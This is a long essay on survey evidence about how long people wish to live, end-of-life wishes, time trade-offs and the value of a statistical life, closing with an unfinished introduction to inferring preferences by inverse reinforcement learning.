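Ruth's answer of 90 years is typical. The polling organisation Pew Research Center (2025) asked 8,750 American adults, "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?" The median answer was 90 and the mean was 91, about 13 years more than the life expectancy of an American baby. Sixteen percent wanted to die before 80, and 8% gave no answer. People had to type a number no higher than 200, so nobody could answer "forever", but few seem to have wanted to, since only 5% gave an age above 120.

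Many of the answers were round numbers. Pew Research Center published the same results in two sets of age bands, and the differences between them show how many people chose the ages at the boundaries. 16% gave an age below 80 and 25% gave 80 or below, so about 9% must have said exactly 80. By the same arithmetic, about 15% said exactly 90 and 18% exactly 100, so about four in ten adults chose one of these three ages. Someone who says 90 has probably not compared it with 91. Medical Xpress (2017) describes interviews with 90 people aged 62 and over in Germany, China and the United States, who were reluctant to name any age and wanted a longer life only if they stayed healthy.

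The typical American answer has barely changed in twelve years. Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) surveyed 2,012 adults by telephone, and the median ideal lifespan was again 90. Sixty-nine percent gave an age from 79 to 100, 14% gave 78 or less, and 9% wanted to live past 100, including 4% who wanted to live past 120. In 2025, 11% wanted to live past 100, but that survey was mostly online, and people may answer differently online than they do to an interviewer.

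Surveys in other countries have produced similar numbers. *To Live or Die* (Araújo, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of 715 university students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia, of whom 26% wanted to reach 100 and 21% wanted to live less than 80 years. *Longevity: Between Aspiration and Everyday Life* (Buder and Biró, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 5,000 people aged 18 to 74 in Germany, France, Sweden, the United States and Japan. People wanted to live longer than their country's life expectancy at birth in every country except Japan, where they wanted fewer years. In all five countries, a large majority put enjoying life ahead of living long.

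### People who name 90 and would accept 120

In its 2013 survey, Pew Research Center also asked whether people would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Thirty-eight percent said yes and 56% said no. The share who said yes was four times the share who had named an age above 100 earlier in the same interview.

Some of those who wanted the treatment must have named an ideal lifespan shorter than the 120 years or more it offered. Nine percent of adults had named an age above 100, and another 9% had not named one. Even if all of these people wanted the treatment, about 20% of adults had named an age of 100 or less and still said yes to living to at least 120. They need not have contradicted themselves. The interviewers asked for an ideal lifespan before they mentioned any treatment, and people presumably pictured old age as it is now. Ruth may have done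 the same when she answered 90, and if so, her answer is weak evidence of whether she would want a treatment she had not heard of.

Although most people turned the treatment down, 68% thought that most others would want it. They were badly wrong about what other people would tell an interviewer. Perhaps people misjudge each other, or perhaps some wanted the treatment but did not like to say so. Two-thirds also expected that only the wealthy would get it, so wanting it might have sounded greedy. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, suggest studying whether people expect others to be in better or worse health than themselves. Pew's figures don't show which of these explanations is right.

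### How the question changes the answer

Donner and colleagues suspected that people turn down longer lives because they imagine decades of frailty. They asked 1,000 people to choose between living to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely, under three promises. When promised a youthful mind without a youthful body, or the reverse, 65% chose 85. When promised both, only 20% chose 85, and 42% chose to live indefinitely. Of those who had chosen 85 when promised only one, 70% switched to 120 or more when promised both.

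This is a large effect, but the design may have exaggerated it. The same people answered all three versions, so they could see that only health varied and might have felt that it ought to matter. Donner and colleagues found a smaller difference in a second survey, of 1,500 people, in which 74% wanted to live to 120 or longer if their health was guaranteed and 57% wanted to even if it wasn't.

That 57% is surprising, because only 7% of Pew's respondents in 2025 typed an age of 120 or more. The samples differ, but the form of the question probably matters more. Many people who wouldn't think to type 120 will agree to it when someone suggests it.

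The choice of options can also push answers down. The writer David Ewing Duncan polled about 30,000 people at his talks on biotechnology and life extension, and let them imagine breakthroughs in anti-ageing medicine. The philosopher Ingemar Patrick Linden reports in *A Philosopher's Case Against Death* that around 60% wanted to live 80 years, 30% wanted 120, nearly 10% wanted 150 and fewer than 1% wanted to live forever. The two lowest options were 80 and 120, so anyone who wanted 90 or 95 years had to choose between them, and 80 was closer. People who attend such talks are not a cross-section of the public, and they might have been expected to be keener than most on longer lives.

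A promise of health does not always have the effect that Donner and colleagues found. In *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* (Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), interviewers went door to door in Singapore in 2024 and asked people how long they would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health forever. About 65% of the 2,003 adults in the final sample chose the 60-to-90-year range, and only about 8% wanted more than 120 years.

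Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that culture explains the contrast with the American results, citing an earlier survey in which people in Hong Kong and Taiwan wanted shorter lives than Germans and Americans did. Culture may be part of the explanation, but the two surveys also offered different options. Three of the four choices in the American survey were above 100, while the Singapore survey included a band that ended at 90 and had no option of living forever. The Singapore sample was also drawn from addresses across the country, so it represents the public better than an online market-research panel would.

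Two YouGov polls in Britain gave very different results. In 2018 YouGov asked people to suppose that ageing could be halted and good physical and mental health guaranteed. Seventeen percent wanted to live forever, and 40% did not want to reach 100. For *Will it be possible to live forever?*, YouGov asked people to imagine that they would stop ageing, with their body at the age they most desired and their mental abilities intact. This time 41% said they would like to live forever and 42% would not.

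The most likely reason is that the second poll asked for a yes or a no, while the first evidently let people choose shorter lives. Someone whose ideal was 500 years would not choose "forever" if she could give that answer, but she might well prefer it to the usual 80. Her yes would mean only that she wanted to live much longer than she expected to.

Answers to other questions about endless life fall between these figures. Theos/Faraday's *Scientific Immortality* (2022) reports that 19% of 5,153 people would like to live forever if scientists could engineer it, while 60% would not. Two researchers in Texas asked about 900 American adults whether they would take a pill that let them "live forever at your current age". Futurism's *Only One Third of US Adults Would Take an Immortality Pill* reports that 33% said yes, 42% said no and 25% were unsure, and that more would have considered it if they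 had been younger. *Who Wants to Live Forever?*, an article on the life-extension site Lifespan.io, quotes the question's wording in full. In Oxford Longevity Project's *The Global Longevity Survey 2024*, which covered 25 countries, 37% wished to live forever.

| Who asked | What people could assume | Wanted to live forever |
|---|---|---|
| Duncan, at his talks | Breakthroughs in anti-ageing medicine | Under 1% |
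| YouGov, Britain, 2018 | No ageing, good health guaranteed | 17% |
| Theos/Faraday | Scientists could engineer it | 19% |
| Texas researchers | A pill that fixes them at their current age | 33% |
| YouGov, Britain, second poll | No ageing, a body of the age they choose | 41% |
| Donner and colleagues | Lasting mental and physical youth | 42% |

Neither the pill question nor the Theos/Faraday statement mentions whether people could change their minds later, so some who said no may have wanted a very long life and feared only being unable to end it.

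Asking about death instead of life may slightly lower the ages people give. In May 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 American adults for "the ideal age to die", and 45% chose 90 or older (*More Americans pick 90 or older as the right age to die*, 2026). Among those who gave Pew an age in 2025, the share was about 59%. The surveys also differed in other ways, since Verasight told people to consider both quality and quantity of life and had them choose from a list of age ranges.

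Survey results also change when people must choose between health and a longer life. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) describes a poll of 1,000 adults for National Geographic. Sixty-four percent would choose a shorter life free of decline over a longer one with frailty, but 61% would stop their biological clock at a particular age if they could. Someone who wants many healthy years could give both answers, so choosing the shorter life over frailty doesn't mean that she wants a short life.

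### Age, religion and the reasons people give

Older Americans tend to want to live to later ages than younger ones do. In Pew's 2013 survey, 19% of younger adults wanted to live no longer than 78, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. The median for adults under 30 was 85. In the Verasight poll, half of those over 65 chose 90 or older, compared with 36% of those under 30.

This is roughly what we would expect if people's limits recede as they approach them. For a student, 78 is decades away, but a 75-year-old woman who named it would be saying that three more years are enough. However, these surveys compare different people at one time rather than following the same people as they age. People who reach 75 are healthier than average for their generation, and they may have always wanted long lives. Rosenthal and colleagues also found no link between age and desired lifespan in Singapore.

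Radical life extension appeals less to older people. In a 2013 survey, 31% of Americans aged 65 and over wanted treatments to live to 120 or more, compared with 43% of those aged 30 to 49. It also appeals more to men than to women. In the same survey, 43% of men and 34% of women wanted the treatments, and in the Theos/Faraday survey, 25% of men and 12% of women wanted to live forever.

In the Pew survey, people who believed in life after death were about as likely to want the treatments (39%) as those who did not (37%). Freethink, an online magazine, reports a "remarkably strong" association between belief in an afterlife and interest in prolonging life, but Pew's national sample deserves weight. Churchgoing mattered within some groups. Among white evangelical Protestants, 22% of weekly churchgoers wanted the treatments, compared with 40% of those who went less often.

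Many of the reasons people give for refusing are about society. Two-thirds of Pew's respondents thought longer lives would strain natural resources, and the same share expected doctors to offer the treatments before fully understanding the health effects. Fifty-eight percent called the treatments fundamentally unnatural. Of those who thought radical life extension would be bad for society, 83% did not want it for themselves. In the National Geographic poll, people who saw no social benefit in lifespans above 150 worried most about overpopulation and economic strain. Of everyone in that poll, 63% feared outliving their savings, but only 16% would retire later in exchange for ten healthy years.

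Someone who refuses a longer life because she thinks it unfair for the rich to live to 150 might still love to live to 150 herself. Anyone acting for her has good reason to respect her refusal, but should not conclude that she wants no more years.

Boredom and the loss of other people come up more clearly in interviews with the very old. Araújo and colleagues studied 121 Portuguese people aged 100 or more who had no severe cognitive impairment. Asked to what age they would like to live and whether they longed for death, 31% showed a wish to live longer, 31% did not want to, and 38% took no clear position. Most of this last group left the matter to God. Among those who did not want to live longer, one complained that time passed slowly, especially at night. Another no longer recognised anybody when going out for coffee, and one wished to have died when their young children did. Others felt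 useless or feared being a burden.

Those who wanted to live longer often mentioned their families. One hoped to see a grandson graduate, the kind of wish that Williams thought gives a person a reason to stay alive. Those who wanted more life also tended to rate their health as good, to have someone to confide in and to be in pain less often. These centenarians are poor evidence about someone who reaches 100 with the body of a 40-year-old, but they do show that the step premise fails for many people as human lives now go, unless those who wanted no more life at 100 had felt that way since childhood.

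### Adaptation or a considered limit

Every semester, Linden asked the students in his course on the philosophy of death how long they would ideally want to live. The vast majority were content with a natural lifespan. At first he suspected they were pretending, to comfort themselves and each other. He later came to believe that they meant it and had absorbed an acceptance of death found nearly everywhere in human culture, from the Epic of Gilgamesh and the Stoics to *The Lord of the Rings*. He calls this the Wise View and thinks it is false. On this reading, people who say 90 have adapted to a limit nobody could change, and they might want far more if they believed they could have it.

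The bioethicist Daniel Callahan took the same acceptance as evidence of a sound judgement. According to Linden, Callahan held that a person can have lived a full life by 65, and that a death after 80 is sad but not a tragedy. He based this on a "persistent pattern of judgment" about what it means to live out a life. Pew's medians fit that pattern quite well. But everyone who made those judgements knew they could not live much longer than 100, so Linden's account can explain the pattern too.

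Linden's argument has a gap, because an attitude that people learned from their culture is not necessarily mistaken. He also writes that our actions already show that we want youth and life and hate ageing and death. But those actions, such as seeing a doctor or taking a tablet, express preferences about the near future. To conclude from them that we want a life without a natural limit, he would need the inference that Hauskeller criticized in Bostrom.

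For many people the number may reflect an expectation of illness rather than adaptation or an idea of a complete life. The 70% who switched from 85 to at least 120 in the study by Donner and colleagues are the clearest example. A limit based on illness can be carefully considered, as in the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel's well-known 2014 essay *Why I Hope to Die at 75*. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* summarizes Emanuel as arguing that after 75 people's physical and mental capacities decline until their remaining years burden them and those who love them. Somebody who accepts this argument has no reason to die at 75 if the decline doesn't come.

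But poor health can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the 40% of Britons who would not want to reach 100 even with their health guaranteed, or for most of the Singaporeans. Their answers fit both Linden's reading and Callahan's.

The simplest version of the adaptation theory predicts that groups who die younger will want shorter lives. Among Americans the pattern is closer to the opposite. Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025) compares the ages people want with official life expectancies at birth:

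| Group | Average age wanted | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Black adults | 95 | 74 |
| White adults | 91 | 78 |
| Hispanic adults | 89 | 81 |
| Asian adults | 85 | 85 |
| Men | 93 | 76 |
| Women | 88 | 81 |

Of the five nations Buder and Biró surveyed, Japan has the longest life expectancy and is the only one where people want fewer years than they can expect to live. People might still be adapting to something broader than their own country's life expectancy, such as a shared idea of how long any human being can live. If so, they should want more years when they think more are possible. Pew's 2013 survey offers some support, since 45% of those who had heard of radical life extension wanted it, compared with 32% of those who had heard nothing. But people who like the idea are more likely to read about it.

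Questions about other people's lives are also informative, because they set aside the fear of one's own death. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, describes an unpublished survey in which 198 Britons chose between possible future populations. Sixty-nine percent preferred 2 million people living 100 years to 64 million living 75. That would be a strange choice if they thought a life was more or less complete at 75 or 80, unless they simply preferred a smaller population. The preference for longer lives weakened at around 150 years, with only 36% preferring 2 million people living 200 years to 8 million living 150. So these people may well have had an idea of a long enough life, but one far longer than most people say they want for themselves.

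An experiment could separate the readings better. Researchers could ask a large sample how long they would want to live if guaranteed good health, and tell a random half to suppose also that people around them already commonly live to 150. Higher answers from this half would favour adaptation, since the extra information should make little difference to people with a settled view about when a life is complete. Researchers could also remove people's stated reasons for a limit one at a time, by asking them to suppose that their friends would live as long as they did, that everyone could have the treatment and that anyone could stop. If people still gave the same limit, it would be a good candidate for a considered view.

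Following the same people for decades would show whether the age they want to reach changes. Someone who wants to live to 80 when asked at 30, to 90 when asked at 60, and to 97 when asked at 85 does not seem to have been reporting a fixed idea of a complete life. Lang and Rupprecht (2019), in *Motivation for Longevity Across the Life Span*, suggest that people's attitudes to living long are part of wider beliefs, such as their acceptance of death, and may depend on health and culture. If so, even people who have thought hard about the question would probably change their answers somewhat.

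Even if the experiment clearly favoured adaptation, it would not show which answer is really a person's own. A woman who raised her answer from 90 to 150 on hearing that her neighbours lived to 150 would be adapting again, to a new norm, so both answers would depend on what she took to be normal.

Ruth's daughter has no such experiment, but she may remember why her mother said 90. If Ruth said it because she had watched her own mother spend her nineties in bed, a treatment that kept Ruth active would remove the reason for the limit. If Ruth said that 90 years was a whole life and she wanted hers to be about that long, good health at 91 would not be enough to set her answer aside.

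## Wishes and choices close to death, and the price people put on risk

Most people who told Pew Research Center how long they would like to live had no particular reason to expect death soon. For someone with terminal cancer, wanting another week is a practical matter, and her answers test the step premise more directly than Ruth's answers can at 60.

### The will to live from one day to the next

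In *Will to live in the terminally ill*, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999) asked cancer patients in a palliative care unit to rate their will to live twice a day for as long as they stayed. The patients marked a 100-millimetre line that ran from a complete will to live to none, and similar lines for pain, nausea, anxiety and other symptoms. Of the 585 patients admitted between November 1993 and May 1995, 168 were well enough to take part and agreed to.

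The patients' ratings usually changed very little, with a median change under 10 mm whether the two ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change, averaged over the patients, was 33 mm for ratings 12 hours apart, 36 mm for 24 hours, 49 mm for a week and 68 mm for 30 days.

Chochinov and colleagues concluded that dying patients' will to live fluctuates substantially. The short-term maximums only weakly support this, because the largest of many changes will look dramatic even if a patient's will to live is fairly stable. The average stay was 22 days, which gives about 43 changes from one rating to the next. If the ratings varied at random, with a median change of 9 mm, the largest change would be about 33 mm. The 30-day figure is harder to explain this way, so some patients' will to live probably did change a lot within a month.

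Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and a general sense of well-being were the best predictors of a patient's rating. Carver (1999), in a commentary also called *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill*, notes that anxiety and depression mattered more at first, and breathlessness more as death came closer. A low rating on a given day may therefore reflect the patient's breathing more than her view of her life.

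Tataryn and Chochinov later sorted the same patients by the trend in their ratings, as Psychiatric News reported. Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, did much the same with 107 patients in Portugal and Spain, who rated their will to live once a day for 30 days. The numbers of patients with each pattern were:

| Will to live | Canada | Portugal and Spain |
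|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 95 | 56 |
| Moderate throughout | 19 | 18 |
| Low throughout | 5 | 4 |
| Falling | 29 | 23 |
| Rising | 16 | 3 |

More than half of the patients in both studies kept a strong will to live while they were dying, and in about one in five it weakened, sometimes steeply. The line Julião and colleagues fitted to the ratings of a 38-year-old woman with gastric cancer drops from a full will to live to none in about 23 days. The true share of patients whose will to live weakened may be higher, because 35 of the people the researchers approached declined to take part when their condition got worse, and those who took part supplied only 69% of the ratings.

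But a patient whose will to live has weakened, even one who marks the line near the bottom, might still prefer another day to death in five minutes, and the step premise requires only that preference. If all 23 patients in Portugal and Spain whose ratings fell had stopped wanting another day, the premise would have failed at a rate of roughly 6% a week, compared with the 1 in 10,000 in the earlier calculation for Ruth. The real rate for such patients must be lower than 6%, but the ratings are not enough to calculate it.

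The will to live rose in only a few patients, but they matter to anyone who has to act on a refusal, because staff who treated a low rating in the first week as final would have been wrong about them. In the Canadian study, these patients had the worst nausea of any group when they arrived, and Psychiatric News suggests that relieving nausea might help patients want to live again.

### How much time people would give up for better health

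A time trade-off measures how someone weighs length of life against health. An interviewer asks the person to choose between a year in their present health and a shorter time in excellent health, and varies the shorter time until the person finds the two equally good. If that happens at nine months, their present health has a utility of 9/12, or 0.75. Someone who would give up no time has a utility of 1.

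In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) asked 414 patients this question. On average, patients equated a year in their current state with 9.7 months in excellent health, but their answers varied widely. Sixty-nine percent would give up at most one month of the year for excellent health, while 6% would prefer two weeks or less in excellent health to a full year in their current state.

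Only 31% of these patients called their quality of life excellent or very good, so many who thought their lives were mediocre still wanted to keep nearly all the time they had. Their quality-of-life ratings correlated only modestly (0.28) with how much time they would trade. Even if Ruth's daughter was right that her mother's life had become poor, she could be wrong to infer that her mother wanted less of it.

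Tsevat and colleagues also asked the people who would make decisions for the patients to guess their answers. These surrogates thought the patients would give up more time than the patients actually would. They underestimated the patient's score by an average of only 0.05, or about 18 days in a year, but one in five underestimated it by the equivalent of three months or more. Raising every guess of the score by 0.05 would do almost nothing about these large errors. Tsevat and colleagues recommend asking the patients themselves.

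When the researchers repeated the question a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up about two weeks less of the year than before. The change is small and excludes the patients who had died, but it compares people with their own earlier answers. In the Los Angeles Times article *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, Tsevat said that people may be reluctant to give up time because they adapt to illnesses they once thought unendurable. He and his colleagues had earlier found that the answers of patients with HIV or AIDS stayed stable as the disease progressed.

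Older people outside hospital seem more willing than Tsevat's patients to trade years of life for better health. *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010) used a 2002 survey of older Americans, who equated ten years in imperfect health with 6.86 years in perfect health. At the rate Tsevat's patients gave for a single year, the figure would have been 8.1 years. People may give up the last few years of a decade more easily than the last few months of the coming year, but this is only one possible explanation, because the groups and the questions also differed.

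Ayalon and King-Kallimanis also found that people who thought their health was worse were more willing to give up years of life to improve it. That makes sense, since they had more to gain, but it is evidence against any general rule that illness makes people want to keep every day they have.

### What healthy people expect to want

If Ruth imagines being bedridden at 88, she may well think she would not want treatment. People already in poor health tend to disagree. For *Current health and preferences for life-prolonging treatments*, Winter and Parker (2007) asked 304 people aged 60 and over in the Philadelphia area whether they would want each of four treatments in nine different states of health. AHRQ's *Living wills should be updated, since preferences for life-prolonging treatments change* lists the treatments as gall bladder surgery, antibiotics for pneumonia, resuscitation and tube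 feeding.

People with more physical limitations wanted all four treatments more than healthier people did, and the gap was widest for the worst states of health. For those states, the fittest people tended to refuse treatment.

Winter and Parker explain this with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose. On their reading, two distant prospects look more alike than two near ones. At 60, Ruth may see little difference between being bedridden at 88 and being dead at 88, because both are remote and bad. At 88, she would be comparing having visitors that afternoon with not existing. *Affective Forecasting and Advance Care Planning* (Winter, Moss and Hoffman, 2009) therefore treats the healthy person's view as a forecasting error.

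The same distance may affect surveys that ask people to imagine misfortunes. Columbia Public Health's *How Long People Want to Live Depends on a Hypothetic Illness* describes a study of 825 Norwegians aged 60 and over. The age they wanted to live to was much lower when they imagined adverse health or life conditions. Their answers are good evidence of what they dread but weaker evidence of what they would want if those conditions arose.

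However, Winter and Parker questioned different people at one time, so the healthy ones may never come to share the views of the sick. A group's wishes can also change because some of its members die. *Will-to-live and survival in a 10-year follow-up among older people* (2012) describes 283 people in Helsinki, aged 75 to 90, who said how many more years they wished to live. Ten years later, 68% of those who had wished for fewer than five years were dead, against 33% of those who had wished for more than ten. This was partly because the first group was older and sicker, but a difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, illness and depressive feelings. So a smaller share of a group of frail 88-year-olds will have wanted short lives than of the same generation at 75, even if no one has changed their mind.

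Illness itself may also matter less than the changes in mental health and quality of life that come with it. Lawton, Moss and colleagues (1999) asked 600 people aged 70 and over how many years they would want to live under each of ten health conditions. Under eight of the ten, people who placed a higher value on their lives wanted more years, even after the researchers adjusted for health, quality of life and mental health. *Changes over 4 years in health, quality of life, mental health* (2007) followed 335 people over 70. Once the analysis included mental health and quality of life, changes in physical health had little to do with changes in how people valued their lives. Ruth's daughter would learn more by asking whether her mother was depressed and how she spent her days than by counting diagnoses.

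According to *Social Support and Commitment to Life and Living*, the will to live is high in most people but appears to decline with age and with severe illness. Someone's will to live can fall when she becomes ill and still be stronger than she predicted. Suppose Ruth rates her will to live at 95 out of 100 today and predicts that it would be 20 if she were bedridden. If it turned out to be 60, it would have fallen by 35 points but still be three times what she predicted.

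### Whether the limit moves

In *Desired lifetime and end-of-life desires across adulthood from 20 to 90*, Lang, Baltes and Wagner (2007) found that people in two national samples of Germans wanted to live to around 85, with few differences between age groups. This is little sign that people want to reach a higher age as they get older, as older Americans' wish for longer lives had suggested. Araújo and colleagues report that in Finland, between 33% and 37% of people in their seventies and older wanted to reach 100.

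*Ideal Life Expectancy* (Rupprecht, 2023) reports more informative research, which questioned the same people more than once. The length of life they considered ideal hardly changed during the coronavirus pandemic, although fear of death peaked at the pandemic's start. However, the gap between how long people wanted to live and how long they expected to live narrowed in old age.

That is evidence against limits that shift with every scare, but part of this research followed people for only two years, too short to test for a slow drift. People also like round numbers, which might hide a limit that receded by a year every year. Ruth could give 90 as her limit when she is 60, 65 and 80, and then give 95 when she is 87.

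Seeing great age up close may also change how long people want to live. Araújo and colleagues cite a study of 115 close relatives of centenarians, 57% of whom wanted to reach 100 themselves. These relatives set conditions, such as not being bedridden and being able to express their wishes. Perhaps they had learned that life at 100 can be worth living, though they may also have expected to inherit a long life.

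The centenarians who wanted to live longer often asked for only a little more time. One said that "another month or two is already good", and another hoped to reach at least 103. Nagel's argument starts from wishes like these.

### Paying to avoid a small risk

People also show how much they want to live when they pay for safety. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. It is the payment divided by the reduction in risk:

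$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10,000,000

The life is called statistical because nobody knows whose it will be. The figure helps planners decide whether a safer road junction is worth its cost, since the junction slightly reduces the risk to a great many drivers. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped introduce the idea in the 1960s, warned that he was discussing the worth of reducing the probability of death in a group, not the worth of a human life.

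Many estimates of the price people put on risk come from wages. If dangerous jobs pay more than otherwise similar safe ones, the difference suggests how much extra workers demand for accepting the risk. Dupuy and Galichon's *A Note on the Estimation of Job Amenities and Labor Productivity* (2015, later revised) puts the value of a statistical life at $6.3 million, using American data for 2017. *Risk without reward* (2023) argues that such estimates are highly unreliable, and remarks that danger is the only job characteristic for which a whole literature claims to find extra pay. Workers who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than other people do, in which case their wages would understate what everyone else would demand.

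Even a perfect estimate would not show what Ruth would pay to escape certain death. Suppose she would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so the correct estimate for her is $10 million. If a robber with a gun demanded that much to spare her life, she could not pay, because everything she owns and could borrow comes to $500,000.

Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2022), in *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic and at Gunpoint*, estimated this last amount, which they call the gunpoint value. They built a mathematical model of people who decide how much to spend, invest and put into their health while facing a risk of death. They then fitted it to survey data on nearly 8,000 people. The average results were:

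- value of a statistical life: $4.98 million
- human capital, meaning future earnings less the cost of maintaining the ability to earn them: $300,000
- gunpoint value: $251,000

So the straight-line figure is about 20 times what the average person would pay to avoid certain, immediate death. An earlier version of the paper (Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour, 2018) put the first amount at $8.35 million and the second at $447,000. Both fell by over 40% before publication, but the ratio barely changed, which suggests it is more dependable than either amount.

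The gunpoint value is a hypothetical amount that the model implies for people whose everyday decisions the survey recorded. The model doesn't include any wish to leave money to others. If Ruth wanted her granddaughter to have her savings, she might refuse to hand over all of them.

A much simpler formula shows how the straight line fails. Let being alive with w dollars have a utility of w^(1/20), and let being dead have a utility of 0. The power of 1/20 is there only to reproduce the factor of 20. Ruth has $500,000 and faces a risk p of immediate death. The most she would pay to remove the risk is the amount v that leaves her as well off as taking her chances with all her money:

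(500,000 − v)^(1/20) = (1 − p) × 500,000^(1/20)

Solving for v gives v = 500,000 × (1 − (1 − p)^20).

| Risk removed | Most she would pay | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $999 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $91,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 20 | $321,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $439,000 | $1 million |
| Certain death | $500,000 | $10 million |

The straight line fits almost perfectly for the risks people usually face, and it still fits tolerably at 1 in 20. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) mentions an expert who said what he would pay to avoid risks of death from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 20. His answers were within a factor of two of a straight line at $20 million per life. Over that range, Ruth's payments in the table also fit a straight line that closely. An observer could check those choices, find that a single value per life fits them fairly well, and still be wrong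 by a factor of 20 about certain death.

The payments level off because each one leaves her with less money, so the remaining dollars matter more. There is also an opposite effect, since a person who will probably die anyway has little reason to save money. Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2021, online appendix) cite the economists John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser, who argued that the first effect is stronger when the risk is large. In their example, a community near a toxic waste dump might raise $1 million to cut its risk by 10%, but a single person who faced all of that risk would be unlikely to pay as much.

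An economics teacher's blog post, *Reconciling the human capital and willingness-to-pay approaches* (2022), objects that people seem to value a known life more than a statistical one. Schelling himself had noticed that communities will spend millions to rescue someone trapped in a mine but refuse to spend a few hundred thousand on road improvements that would save a life every year. But other people share the cost of the miner's rescue, so the miner's own wealth doesn't limit the spending, and a gunpoint value of $251,000 is compatible with a rescue that costs $5 million.

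For the same reason, Ruth's $500,000, which is all she has, doesn't measure how much she wants to live. Her small payments were sincere and consistent, but multiplying them up still gives a false prediction. This closely parallels inferring a wish for endless life from a wish for another week, except that the prediction about Ruth's payments fails because she runs out of money. Accepting Nagel's next week costs her nothing, so her payments are no evidence that her wish for more weeks will run out too.

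Time may have a similar effect. The 2018 version of the gunpoint paper quotes a claim by the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues that people will pay less for an additional year the more years they have left. If so, a dying woman's last month can be worth nearly everything to her, and multiplying its value by 12,000 would badly overstate what she would give for another thousand years.

### When the distant wish and the near one differ

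Suppose Ruth writes at 60 that she would rather die than live bedridden, and at 88, bedridden and clear-headed, she asks for antibiotics for her pneumonia. If she wrote the instruction because she expected to be miserable, she now has much better evidence, and her doctors should give her the antibiotics. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* reports on 50 elderly people who judged various states of impaired health twice, 5 to 16 months apart. Someone might rate a state as worse than death and, only six months later, as better than death, so an instruction written 28 years ago deserves even less confidence than one written six months ago.

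Being close to death does not always improve a person's judgement. In *Desire for death in the terminally ill*, Chochinov, Wilson and Enns found depressive syndromes in 59% of the terminally ill patients who wanted to die and in 8% of those who did not. After two weeks, they were able to reinterview six of the patients who had wanted to die, and the desire had weakened in four. Six is a very small sample, but together with the Canadian patients whose will to live rose, it is a reason to treat the depression or the nausea and then ask again. However, a patient in great pain has to endure it during the wait.

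Sometimes there is no single near wish to follow. *I live my own life*, a study of nursing home residents with an average age of 88, measured the will to live and the wish to die separately. Most residents who scored high on one scored low on the other, but 11 of 117 scored moderate to high on both. If a carer asked one of these 11 a yes-or-no question, the answer could depend on which wish the question brought to mind.

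A wish expressed close to death has less authority when the earlier wish didn't depend on a prediction of how the person would feel. Ruth might have refused treatment because she wanted her savings to pay for her granddaughter's education, or because she thought severe dementia would be a bad end to her life. Finding at 88 that she was fairly content would not show that she had been mistaken about either. The studies of sick and healthy people help show how well people predict their feelings, but they can't settle whether a woman who no longer remembers her reasons should be able to override them.

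A wish made close to death is about the near future, so Ruth's request for antibiotics is an excellent reason to treat this pneumonia but a poor reason to commit her to another fifty years. If the new treatment has to continue for as long as it works, her daughter can agree to it for a month at a time and ask Ruth again on several days when she is breathing easily and in roughly her usual mood. If Ruth can't answer, her daughter has to guess, and she should remember that people in her position more often underestimate than overestimate how much life the patient wants.

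## Learning from observed choices: several goals fit the same data

Ruth's daughter can draw on decades of knowing her mother to guess what Ruth wants. A computer system that managed Ruth's care would have little more than a record of her choices. The usual way to infer what someone wants from such a record is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse method looks for a reward function that would explain somebody's observed behaviour.

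Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method. Researchers inferred from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and used the result to recommend routes that were 16 to 24% better. Unlike a system that only copies past drivers, one that uses these inferred trade-offs can judge a road that none of them had taken, provided the road differs from the old ones only in things like traffic and hills.

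### How the inference works

The system first records what a person chose and what else she could have chosen. It then needs an assumption about how well she chooses. Nobody chooses perfectly, so researchers usually assume that people pick better options more often, but not always. In the most common version, if saying yes to an offer adds d to a person's utility, the chance that she says yes is

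1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where β measures how reliably she chooses. At β = 0 she answers at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the better option. The last step is to find a reward function that makes the recorded choices likely.

Suppose Ruth says yes on 999 mornings out of 1,000. Then βd is about 6.9. She may value another day at 6.9 and have a β of 1, or value it at 0.69 and have a β of 10. Both fit her answers equally well, but this does little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong assumption about randomness only rescales the reward, which leaves the ranking of options unchanged.

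The shape of the function matters much more. Ruth's nephew Tom is 20, and he too says yes every morning. Here are three possible utility functions for L more years of life, with death now at 0. The third rises until his 90th birthday and then falls by one unit a year. Someone offers him a choice between living 60 more years for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 1,000 more years and a 90% chance of immediate death.

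| Utility of L further years | One more day now | 60 certain years | The gamble | Tom's choice |
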